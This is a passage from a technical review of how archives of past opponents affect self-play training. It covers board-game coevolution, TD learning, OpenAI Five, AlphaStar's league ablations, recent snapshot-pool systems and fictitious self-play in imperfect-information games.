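| Marker with evolution strategy | 13 | 49 | 372 |
| Evolution strategy alone | 6 | 35 | 150 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 30 | 26 | 5 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| PSRO, with a tenth of the full budget | 100 | 800 | 3,120 |

With 1,000 moves, a full PSRO run without parallel computing would take almost nine hours, while the marker method takes about six minutes. Parallel computing cut PSRO's time to half an hour. The two fastest methods need more information about the game, since fictitious play has to calculate best responses and optimistic gradient descent needs gradients. The marker method needs only scores, so it works when a game is available only as a simulator.

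The revision also covers games in which players gain by coordinating. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who hunts it alone gets nothing, so hunting hare is safer. With the marker method, both players ended up choosing the stag at least 99% of the time. In Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to meet but prefer different places, both chose the cooperative option 97% of the time. The evolution strategy did about as well without the marker. It was much less reliable when Shi and colleagues removed the mechanism that adapts how widely it varies its candidates, which probably explains the success better than the marker.

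In the most complicated game, two players shared a resource that could be rich, poor or collapsed. A poor resource was more likely to recover if both players cooperated, and it collapsed if both defected. Over 30 runs, the players learned to cooperate about 95% of the time when the resource was rich, 98% when it was poor and 92% when it had collapsed. They learned fastest in the poor state, where cooperation made the most difference.

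### From probabilities to networks

The learners in these games were far simpler than a neural network that plays a video game. A rock-paper-scissors strategy was a list of probabilities, one for each move, and a resource-game strategy was just a probability of cooperating in each state. Shi and colleagues suggest extending the method to generative adversarial networks and to reinforcement learning with several agents, but have not tested either. No independent group appears to have replicated their results.

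The fitness formula could cause problems in gradient training. With the target, base weight and sharpness from the first table, suppose a network scores 0.5 against the sample. Its fitness rises to 0.86 as its score against the marker approaches 0.9, then falls to 0.75 when that score reaches 0.95. If the training algorithm differentiated the whole formula, the gradient just above the target would train the network to play worse against the marker. Treating the weight as a constant when computing each gradient would avoid this. The network would then always gain from improving against the marker, and a growing share of its training signal would come from the opponents it still loses to.

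## Othello and backgammon: evolution and gradient learning on the same games

Shi and colleagues left neural networks to later work, but board-game researchers had already made part of the comparison. Between 1992 and 2013, they trained similar players by evolution, by gradient and by a mixture of the two. Two of the studies tested evolution and the mixture with and without a hall of fame, and these come closest to showing whether an archive helps gradient training as much as it helps evolution.

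### Learning from the next position

TD-Gammon is a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself (Tesauro, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, 1995). It had no archive, so its only opponent was its current version. According to an MIT course page, *TD-Gammon*, it trained on 1.5 million games and played about as well as the best human player.

A player learns the result of a game only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which moves were good. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets round this by using the player's own later estimates as training targets:

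1. The player estimates how the game will end from the current position, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).
2. It makes the move that leads to the position with the best estimate.
3. If the estimate then rises, the earlier one was probably too low, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise it. If the estimate falls, the algorithm lowers the earlier one.
4. After the last move, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

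Over many games, information about results spreads back from the final positions to earlier ones.

The simplest Othello players below have one weight for each square. To estimate black's prospects, they add the weights of black's squares, subtract the weights of white's, and apply the tanh function to bring the total between −1 and +1. If the estimate changes from *P* to *P*′ after a move, the weight of each square black held before the move changes by *α*(*P*′ − *P*)(1 − *P*²), where *α* is the learning rate. If *α* = 0.01 and the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, each of these weights rises by 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.96, or about 0.003. The weights of the squares white held fall by the same amount, and those of empty squares stay the same.

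### Backgammon by hill-climbing

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) suspected that TD-Gammon owed its success more to the game than to the learning rule. They replaced TD learning with hill-climbing, about the simplest method available. Their network's 3,980 weights all started at zero. In each generation, the program added random noise to a copy of the champion and played the copy against the original. If the copy won enough games, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the copy's.

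The small step guarded against luck, because a weak challenger can win a few games with good dice. In an early version, where a winning copy replaced the champion outright, the networks improved quickly at first but then became mediocre. Pollack and Blair also had the networks play games in pairs, with the same dice and the order of play reversed, and gradually raised the requirement from three wins in four games to seven in eight. The method resembles the evolution strategy that trained Nolfi and Pagliuca's robots, but it uses only one altered copy at a time.

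After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. The best networks reached about 45%. Pollack and Blair also tested the run against its champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and results against all three improved almost steadily. So the run made historical progress without an archive. But success depended on when the requirement for challengers rose. Only one of ten further runs with the same settings produced a competitive player, because the requirement rose too early in the others. When it rose only after more than 15% of challengers had succeeded, all ten runs produced competitive players.

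In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), Tesauro reported testing the networks from his *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992) against Pubeval for the first time. They were substantially stronger than Pollack and Blair's network, which Pollack and Blair had believed was roughly as good. Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear approximation to good play, although the network could represent more. The learning rule therefore seems to have mattered more than Pollack and Blair thought. Still, their network improved for a remarkably long time by playing only its latest version.

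### What the dice do

Pollack and Blair's explanation was that backgammon makes it hard for a self-playing learner to stagnate. In a game such as chess, two copies of a player can settle into the same few lines of play, or aim for draws, and never expose each other's weaknesses. They call this a "mediocre stable state". Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep putting players in unfamiliar positions.

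Backgammon games also stay undecided for a long time. Pollack and Blair took 100 positions at each stage of the game and played each one out with 200 different dice sequences. As long as the two sides' pieces still had to pass each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. Nearly every move could therefore affect the result, whereas in many games an early blunder makes later moves irrelevant. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training on a version of backgammon without these features.

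In another experiment, more directly relevant to archives, Pollack and Blair trained networks against one frozen opponent, the champion from generation 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the first run. The program changed the learner's weights only if the learner lost all its games against this opponent and an altered copy won all of its own. Learning was fast at first and then slowed against the weakest opponent, and started very slowly against the strongest. A version that used the current learner as the opponent beat all three, on average over four runs, because the opponent improved with the learner. Pollack and Blair did not try mixing frozen and current opponents.

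### Five methods, two board games

Othello and Go have no dice, so two fixed players will repeat the same game every time they meet. Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2009), in *Coevolutionary Temporal Difference Learning for Othello*, therefore made a random move 10% of the time during TD learning. Their players had 64 weights, one per square, and looked only one move ahead. They compared five methods:

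- **TD learning** trained a single player against itself.
- **Evolution** bred 50 players, each of which played all the others in every generation.
- **Evolution with a hall of fame** also matched each player against 50 randomly chosen past champions. For a fifth of the offspring, the first parent came from the hall of fame.
- **The hybrid** was evolution, except that every player first learned from one TD self-play game in each generation.
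- **The hybrid with a hall of fame** combined all of these.

Each method had 30 runs of 4.5 million games. Games against past champions counted towards each run's total, so evolution ran for only 900 generations with a hall of fame, compared with 1,800 without one. Any benefit from the archive had to make up for having half as many generations.

In *Evolving Small-Board Go Players Using Coevolutionary Temporal Difference Learning with Archives*, Krawiec, Jaśkowski and Szubert (2011) repeated the comparison on a 5-by-5 Go board. Each player had 25 weights, and each method had 25 runs of two million games. The hybrids used eight TD games per player in each generation.

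In each study, the final players from each method played those from the other four. The table shows the share of the maximum possible points that each method won.

| Method | Othello | Small-board Go |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| Evolution | 25.8% | 43.5% |
| Evolution with hall of fame | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| Hybrid | 58.9% | 49.3% |
| Hybrid with hall of fame | 69.2% | 63.8% |

The hall of fame helped both methods, but evolution gained more in Othello (27 percentage points, against 10 for the hybrid) and the hybrid gained more in Go (more than 14 points, against 6 for evolution). Evolution had more room to improve in Othello because it did so badly there without an archive. With only two games, there is little reason to expect either pattern to hold in a third.

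The choice of test opponents also mattered. Against an Othello player with weights set by hand, the hall of fame again improved both methods. In Go, Krawiec and colleagues used a similar hand-made player and a simple program that tried to keep empty points next to its own stones. Against these two, the hall of fame slowed evolution's learning without improving its final result, and made no clear difference to the hybrid. The tournament opponents were more varied and came from separate runs, but all were linear players trained by one of the same five methods.

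### The missing sixth method

In the hybrids, each player's gradient updates came only from games against itself. The hall of fame was used only to help choose which players bred and to supply some of the parents. The results therefore show that an archive can improve selection among players that also learn by gradient. Neither study gave an archive to TD learning alone, so they don't show whether an archive makes gradient learning itself more stable. A single TD learner playing random snapshots of itself would have been the closest match to the snapshot pools of later self-play systems.

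In self-play, such a learner's estimates predict the result when both sides use its current weights. But against an old snapshot, the result also depends on that snapshot's weaknesses. If the learner's only input is the board, it can't distinguish between opponents, so its estimates would average over the pool.

In Othello, TD learning alone stagnated after several thousand games. The number of weights was not the limit, because the hybrids found much better players with the same 64 weights. Krawiec and colleagues suggest that evolution helps TD learning escape from solutions that no small change can improve. Neither study checked whether the TD learner was cycling or forgetting, so an archive might not have helped it.

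Evolution and TD learning also had different goals, so the comparison is less controlled than it looks. TD learning trains a player to predict results accurately, while evolution rewards only winning. If a player's total for a position is 0.5, its estimate is about 0.46. Doubling all its weights raises the estimate to about 0.76 but leaves the order of the moves unchanged, so the player makes the same moves. The two versions would score equally under evolution, but one of them might have a large prediction error under TD learning.

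Szubert and colleagues tested whether the hybrid benefited only from the extra disturbance to its weights. They reversed the sign of the learning rate in the Othello hybrid with a hall of fame, so that TD learning pushed each player in the wrong direction, and the players became clearly worse. The gradient was therefore contributing useful information, which came from self-play rather than from the archive.

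### Larger players

Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013), in *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning*, moved to Othello players with 567, 2,187 and 8,748 weights. The largest used 12 groups of six squares. Each square can be black, white or empty, so a group has 3⁶ = 729 possible patterns, and the player had a separate weight for each. This lets the value of a square depend on its neighbours, which is impossible with only one weight per square.

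Each method had 24 runs of three million games. Evolution by random mutation did worse as the number of weights in the players grew, while TD learning did better. With 8,748 weights, evolution gained only a few percentage points over a whole run. In the hybrid, evolution only chose which squares each group covered, and TD learning set the weights. This worked well at every size, which suggests that plain evolution was weak because of how it changed the weights rather than how it chose opponents, a problem that an archive can't fix.

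Szubert and colleagues did not include a hall of fame this time. The nearest comparison is with Manning, who combined TD learning with a limited Nash memory to train Othello players of the largest size. These players scored 66% to 68% against the standard hand-made player. TD learning alone and the hybrid, both without an archive, scored between 65% and 70%.

The test was too coarse to show that Nash memory was useless. The hybrid clearly beat TD learning in a tournament, although the two had done equally well against the hand-made player. Another version trained against the hand-made player and scored 80% against it on average. One of its players reached 87.1% and took first place in an online league that ranked entries by this score. Yet this version did worse than the hybrid against other opponents, including the league's top entries. Jaśkowski, Szubert and Liskowski (2014) later compared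 the methods on several measures at once in *Multi-Criteria Comparison of Coevolution and Temporal Difference Learning on Othello*.

### Cycling in Othello, and beyond small players

None of these tournaments measured cycling directly. Samothrakis, Lucas and colleagues (2013), in *Coevolving Game-Playing Agents*, considered cycling a main reason coevolution tends to produce mediocre players. They proposed ways to detect it in a population and an algorithm to minimise it in zero-sum games. They used the algorithm to evolve Othello players with one weight per square, and it found extremely strong players of this type. This suggests cycling may have been holding such players back, though Kumar and colleagues' Core War programs improved even when they cycled often.

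The amount of cycling may also depend on how good the players are. Jaderberg and other researchers at DeepMind hypothesise that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the height and the number of cycles at each level of skill as the width. An archive that helps players in the wide middle could help much less near the top, where there are fewer cycles. A result for weak Othello players might therefore not hold even for strong players of the same game.

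A player with one weight per square also has very little capacity to store different skills. The squares next to a corner are often dangerous while the corner is empty and much safer once the player owns it, but a linear player must give each one a single value. If two opponents call for different values, the player can easily forget how to beat one as it learns to beat the other. A large network might learn both, so it may need less help from an archive. But it could also fit its current opponent more closely, and so may need the archive more.

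In the 8,748-weight players, TD learning changes only the weights of patterns that appear on the board after each move. The players can therefore retain what they learned about rare positions through long periods without practice. Most large neural networks lack this protection because they share their weights across positions.

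## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: leagues and snapshot pools at large scale

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated wrestlers against their own snapshots, the test that the Othello and Go studies left out. In 2019, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used snapshot pools to train networks of well over 100 million weights that could compete with top human players at Dota 2 and StarCraft II. AlphaStar's developers also published numbers that separate the effect of the archive from the effects of other parts of the training.

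### How far back to sample

Bansal and colleagues gave their wrestlers one of two bodies, a four-legged "ant" or a two-legged humanoid. A wrestler won by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of a round ring. The networks learned with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

In a related racing task, training only against the opponent's latest version led to disengagement, where one agent pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable, probably because it gave the weaker agent opponents it could sometimes beat.

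The researchers then varied how old the wrestlers' opponents could be. If the latest snapshot came from iteration *v*, the algorithm drew opponents at random from iterations *δv* to *v*. With *δ* = 0.8, a learner at iteration 1,000 met snapshots from iterations 800 to 1,000. The researchers trained wrestlers, each using one of four values of *δ*, and then had them fight one another. Some of the bouts were draws.

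| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (*δ* = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Last fifth of the run (*δ* = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Last half of the run (*δ* = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole run (*δ* = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version produced the fewest wins for both humanoids and ants. Humanoids did best with opponents from the last half of the run, and ants with opponents from the whole run. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a good opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so a humanoid that draws from the whole run wastes many bouts. Each setting had only one wrestler, so some of these differences may be luck.

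Long training also made wrestlers good at beating their own opponents but worse against wrestlers from runs with a different random seed. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained three networks together, each against current and past versions of all three. The best of them clearly beat the best of three separately trained networks when the wrestlers had humanoid bodies, but was only about equal when they had ant bodies. Nolfi and Pagliuca's robots also did better when several lineages shared an archive, but their shared archive came with more candidates for champion. In Bansal and colleagues' comparison, both sides chose from three, so the number of candidates can't explain the humanoids' advantage.

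### OpenAI Five's scoring rule

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a network to control a whole team over ten months. The network played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against an older snapshot in the other 20%. The older snapshots were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a network forgets how to handle varied opponents because a few strategies are enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

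Each snapshot has a quality score, and the snapshots with higher scores play more often:

1. Every ten iterations, the algorithm adds the current network to the pool and gives it the highest score of any snapshot there.
2. For each game against the pool, it draws snapshot *i* with a probability *p*ᵢ proportional to e raised to the power of the snapshot's score.
3. If the current network wins, the snapshot's score drops by 0.01/(*Np*ᵢ), where *N* is the number of snapshots. If the snapshot wins, its score stays the same.

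Dividing by *p*ᵢ compensates for some snapshots playing less often. On average, a snapshot that the network beats with probability *w* loses 0.01*w*/*N* points per game played against the pool, regardless of how often that snapshot is chosen. Suppose 100 snapshots start with equal scores. After 20,000 pool games, a snapshot that always loses has dropped by about 2 points, and one that loses half the time by about 1. The second is then e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the first. After 40,000 games, it is about 7.4 times as likely.

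Scores never rise, so the rule responds slowly when the network forgets how to beat a snapshot. If the network can no longer beat a snapshot whose score is 5 points below the rest, the gap closes only as the other scores fall. This takes about 100,000 pool games if the network beats the other snapshots half the time.

The scores also show how fast the network is improving. When it improves quickly, old snapshots lose nearly every game and drop out of use. Later in training, OpenAI Five's opponents came from a much longer stretch of its history, which suggests progress had slowed.

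In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of these games, which counted as wins for OpenAI Five, but it won about 99% of the rest too. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

These opponents had played no part in training, so the results are good evidence of global progress. But it is hard to tell from them how much the snapshot pool contributed. Berner and colleagues don't describe a training run without the pool, and they acknowledge that they set many details of the system without full ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component at a time. They also randomized the heroes' starting strength, equipment and other conditions, which could have made the network more robust even without old opponents.

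### Three kinds of agent

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds a base and an army while seeing only part of the map. Players choose one of three races, each with its own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which DeepMind first trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind then trained twelve copies by reinforcement learning for 44 days and added almost 900 snapshots of them to a shared archive. The twelve copies and the archive together form the league.

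| Agent | Number | Trains against | Adds a snapshot | Restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and the whole archive | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current and past main agents | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every snapshot |
| League exploiter | 6 | The whole archive | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After 25% of snapshots |

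The main agents are meant to play well against everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against the whole archive, and 15% against old main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If there are no such opponents, that 15% becomes ordinary self-play.

A main exploiter only has to find a weakness in the current main agents. If it wins less than 20% of its games against them, it can practise on their older snapshots until it is strong enough to learn from the current ones. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. Neither kind of exploiter has to be hard to beat. Restarting an exploiter lets it look for a new weakness instead of refining its last strategy.

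DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player train by exposing flaws in that player's game, rather than by trying to beat everyone. Nolfi and Floreano similarly evolved new robots against one fixed champion and nearly always found a way to beat it. They did this only as a test after training, while AlphaStar's main agents then trained against the exploiters.

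### Weighting opponents by win rate

When a hall of fame draws opponents at random, the learner plays many games against opponents it almost always beats. AlphaStar instead uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which selects each snapshot with probability proportional to (1 − *x*)ᵖ, where *x* is the learner's probability of beating that snapshot. A larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the weight is *x*(1 − *x*), which favours evenly matched opponents.

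Suppose the archive has three snapshots, which the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With *p* = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The third snapshot therefore gets 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of the games. The table compares this with other rules.

| Learner's win rate | Equal chances | 1 − *x* | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
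| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

Vinyals and colleagues' article does not give a value for *p*. An open-source version of the league, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, squares the weights for main agents. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, uses an exponent of one half, which would give the three snapshots 16%, 37% and 47% of the games.

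The weighting matters most for rare but effective strategies. Suppose a main agent always loses to one exploiter and beats each of the other 899 snapshots 90% of the time. If every opponent were equally likely, the agent would meet that exploiter in about 0.1% of its games against the archive, but squared weights raise this to 10%.

A snapshot that always loses gets no training games, but AlphaStar keeps updating its win-rate estimates, partly from separate evaluation games. If the main agent can no longer beat an old snapshot, the updated estimate raises that snapshot's weight again. OpenAI Five does not correct its scores this way.

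The weighting also changes the solution concept. Drawing opponents uniformly rewards a high average score, while favouring the hardest opponents rewards a better worst result. Vinyals and colleagues argue that the worst result matters more in a game with many cycles, where a player with a high average may be easy to exploit.

However, prioritised sampling can itself cause cycling. The earlier archive of 5 rocks, 3 papers and 2 scissors gives an example, with squared weights and draws counted as half a win. A learner that plays paper gives each rock a weight of 0, each paper 0.25 and each scissors 1. Its opponents are then scissors 73% of the time and paper 27% of the time, so its best response is rock. Once it plays rock, most of its opponents are papers, so it switches to scissors, and then back to paper, even though the archive never changes. A network that takes small steps and can mix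 its moves should be less prone to this, but the convergence proof for fictitious play no longer applies.

### What the archive adds

Vinyals and colleagues ran their ablations on a simplified version of the problem, with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. The first comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. The second column gives their Elo ratings against a fixed set of test agents. The third gives their lowest win rate against any of their own past versions, averaged over the run.

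| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritised past | 1,540 | 71% |

All four versions used the same kind of network and the same gradient method, and differed only in their choice of opponents. Plain self-play forgot more. On average, it won less than half its games against whichever earlier version of itself it did worst against, while each method that used the archive won around 70% by the same measure. So the archive also protects a large network trained by gradient methods against forgetting.

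The archive improved playing strength much less. Adding it to plain self-play raised the Elo rating by 21 points, or only one or two percentage points in win rate. Training against the archive alone was much worse than plain self-play, and prioritising the hardest snapshots closed only about a third of the gap. This is probably because old snapshots give a fast-improving learner too little to learn from. In a longer run, the learner might have improved more slowly and the old snapshots might have been more useful.

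Prioritised sampling also barely changed the worst win rate, although that is what it should improve. Its main benefit in this test was faster learning.

Training also penalized AlphaStar whenever its choices drifted from those of the network that imitated humans, which probably limited forgetting too. DeepMind says it used imitation partly to prevent forgetting. In a separate ablation, adding the penalty raised the Elo rating from 1,020 to 1,400, a far larger gain than the archive produced. Without the penalty, agents trained by plain self-play might have forgotten more, and the archive might have made a bigger difference.

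### What the exploiters add

The second comparison started with the best of these methods and added exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues rated the main agents and also measured how well each whole league did against a rival league when both played their equilibrium mixtures. A high score means that a league can exploit its rival without being easy to exploit.

| League | Main agents' Elo | League's relative performance |
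|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters added 284 points, compared with 21 for the archive. An archive filled by a single learner contains only strategies that learner has already used, so it can't expose weaknesses that its earlier versions couldn't exploit. Exploiters are new opponents trained to find such weaknesses. The archive then stores the strategies they find, so the main agents can keep practising against those strategies after the exploiters restart.

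The 284 points probably overstate what the exploiters' goal contributes. Adding exploiters also adds more learners and a larger, more varied archive, and Bansal and colleagues' humanoids improved when three ordinary networks were simply trained together. The test agents also included 20 early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, which may favour main agents that had trained against similar opponents. A league with the same number of learners, all main agents, would show how much the exploiters' goal matters, and one whose main agents met only the current exploiters would show how much it matters to keep past exploiters as opponents.

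In the full league's cross-play matrix, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles of three players that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The gap is partly due to nine of the twelve learners being exploiters. But newer main agents also consistently beat both older main agents and the exploiters, so main agents may improve steadily even when the archive they train against contains many cycles.

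### Progress without a guarantee

The league uses its archive to supply training opponents, not to test new candidates. It adds a snapshot of each main agent every 2 billion steps, whether or not the snapshot is better than the previous one. It adds an exploiter's snapshot early if the exploiter wins enough games, and otherwise adds it when a time limit is reached. By contrast, IPCA and the algorithm of Simione and Nolfi test candidates before keeping them. The league has no equivalent of Nash memory's ratchet, and it returns one network for each race instead of a mixture of strategies.

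Vinyals and colleagues therefore had to measure progress after the fact. They calculated an equilibrium mixture of all players in the league at each point in training. Recent players had most of the weight, as expected if newer strategies beat older ones. One main agent entered the mixture when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, once newer players had overtaken it. The main agents also improved against 17 held-out strategies based on human play.

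The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on StarCraft's European server. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study a known AlphaStar agent over many games. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches don't directly measure how easy AlphaStar would be to exploit in repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

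DeepMind could have used a gate to reject any main agent that had become worse against an old opponent. Its analysis of the league used about 130 million games, enough for roughly 300 between every pair of the league's 900 players, so it could measure differences between snapshots fairly accurately. But the gate could have thrown away 2 billion steps of training that had made the agent better against many other opponents.

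*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker-playing system, does have an entry test. Its league has a fixed size, and a new snapshot replaces the lowest-rated member only if it has a higher Elo rating. This keeps the league strong, but a snapshot can raise the league's average rating while losing to an opponent that earlier snapshots could beat. The rule also removes weak players that might expose a particular fault, which was de Jong's objection to archives of champions. AlphaExploitem makes up for this by also training against older versions of itself, stored separately, and against a set of deliberately flawed players.

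### Snapshot pools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use simpler versions of these methods. FootsiesGym's agents, like OpenAI Five, play their current version in 80% of games. In the rest, they play past snapshots, prioritising the hardest. The archive holds a fixed number of snapshots, all from a single learner, and new ones replace old ones at random. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, training mostly against recent snapshots tended to plateau after about 3 million steps, possibly because the player overfit to a narrow style. Its developers then drew most opponents from earlier in the run.

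Other systems add opponents that aren't snapshots of the learner. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent's own snapshots supply 75% of its opponents. The rest come from a fixed group of 20 other networks, four trained only to drive fast laps and sixteen from separate multi-agent training. They are included because an agent's own snapshots tend to share its strategic habits. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) adds a strong existing agent and scripted opponents to the learner's snapshots, and holds back six other opponents for testing. Its two main versions train with the same league, so comparing them doesn't show the league's effect.

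*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) directly compared training against the current network with training against older snapshots in a four-player card game, and found a small disadvantage for using the snapshots. The table shows how often the finished networks won against three programmed opponents of increasing strength. An average player would win 25% of games.

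| Learning method and opponents | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current network | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, older snapshots | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current network | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, older snapshots | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |

Patwa's explanation is that in a short run, games against old snapshots use up training time on mistakes the network has already learned to punish. This fits AlphaStar's result, where agents trained only against past versions were also weaker. But each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so a gap of three percentage points could be due to chance, although the difference is in the same direction in all six comparisons.

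The two methods may also have trained on different amounts of data. With current opponents, the network learned from all four seats. If old snapshots filled the other three, it learned from only one and got about a quarter as many examples per game. Patwa also did not test a mixture of current and past opponents, which worked best for AlphaStar, or check whether the networks had forgotten how to beat their earlier versions.

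An archive made a much clearer difference in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025). Its language models learned to play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players do better together if they cooperate but are tempted to be selfish. The full method also trained the models against older versions of themselves. When an ablation removed these opponents, the models became greedy and scored about as poorly as greedy players do, averaged over three runs. The archive helped the models avoid settling into mutual greed, which is a stable outcome in these games, so its benefit here was different from preventing cycles.

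### Driving without an archive

Some large-scale self-play works without any archive. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving network trained over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow, where the current network controlled all the road users. It trained without human driving data, yet the paper reports that it beat the previous best results on three independent driving benchmarks. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

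An archive is probably less important for driving than for StarCraft. Road users compete for space, but all of them lose from a collision, so a driver has little reason to keep inventing ways to defeat the others. *SHRED* (2026) explains that Gigaflow also gives its shared network extra inputs, which make road users behave differently from one another at any one time. A learner can therefore meet many kinds of driver without playing its own past versions. This explanation is untested, because there is no matching run with a snapshot pool for comparison.

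*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with different software and several major changes to the training. The drivers didn't reach Gigaflow's performance, although varying their rewards produced the intended range of behaviour. Because the two setups differed in so many ways, the shortfall is not evidence that the drivers needed an archive of past opponents.

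Cars trained by self-play may learn to cooperate with each other in ways that human drivers don't expect. Training against old snapshots might not help much, because they come from the same run and may have learned the same habits. *SPACeR* (2025) instead keeps the cars close to human behaviour by rewarding them for acting like a separate model of human driving, much as AlphaStar's penalty kept it close to human play.

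## Hidden-information games: archives compared with simpler self-play

How much an archive seems to help can depend on the opponents in the test. In small-board Go, for example, the hall of fame improved players' results in a tournament but made no clear difference against two hand-made programs. Some games with hidden information avoid this problem because they are small enough for a computer to calculate exactly how much the best possible opponent would gain against a trained player. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, used five such games to compare archive-based training with policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO. Over 7,000 training runs, the archive-based methods did not outperform policy gradients.

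### Exploitability without test opponents

Information is hidden when a player can't see the opponent's cards, or when both players move at once. A predictable player is then easy to exploit. If a poker player bets only with strong cards, opponents can fold whenever that player bets. Good players therefore usually choose some actions at random.

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that in turn-based games with nothing hidden, such as chess, a learner reaches an equilibrium by repeatedly switching to an exact best response to only its latest opponent. In their poker experiments, the same procedure did not reach one. Games with hidden information are therefore a demanding test of any remedy for cycling.

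Once one player's strategy is fixed, finding the best response to it is a single-player problem. A program can work backwards from the end of the game and choose the best action for each information state (everything the player knows at that point). Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1. If an opponent playing the best response would average 0.6 moving first and −0.2 moving second, the strategy's exploitability is the average of the two, (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Without draws, that opponent would win 60% of its games.

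Before 2025, most researchers who reported exact exploitability used very small games. A common choice was Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues wrote faster software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for games with 6 million to 27 million information states.

### From fictitious play to PSRO

Fictitious play, the method in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, trains each new strategy to be a best response to the average of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of that average eventually reaches zero, but progress can be slow even when every best response is exact. In one of the five games, exploitability was still 0.29 after 512 rounds of fictitious play, while a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for solving poker games, had reached 0.0004.

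Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) replaces the growing collection of strategies with two networks per player. One learns a best response, and the other learns to imitate the player's own past best responses. Training works as follows:

1. Before each game, the player chooses which network to use. In the poker experiments, it chose the best-response network 10% of the time and the average network otherwise.
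2. It stores what happened in a first memory, from which the best-response network learns by reinforcement learning.
3. If it used the best-response network, it also stores its own actions in a second memory.
4. The average network learns to predict the actions in the second memory.

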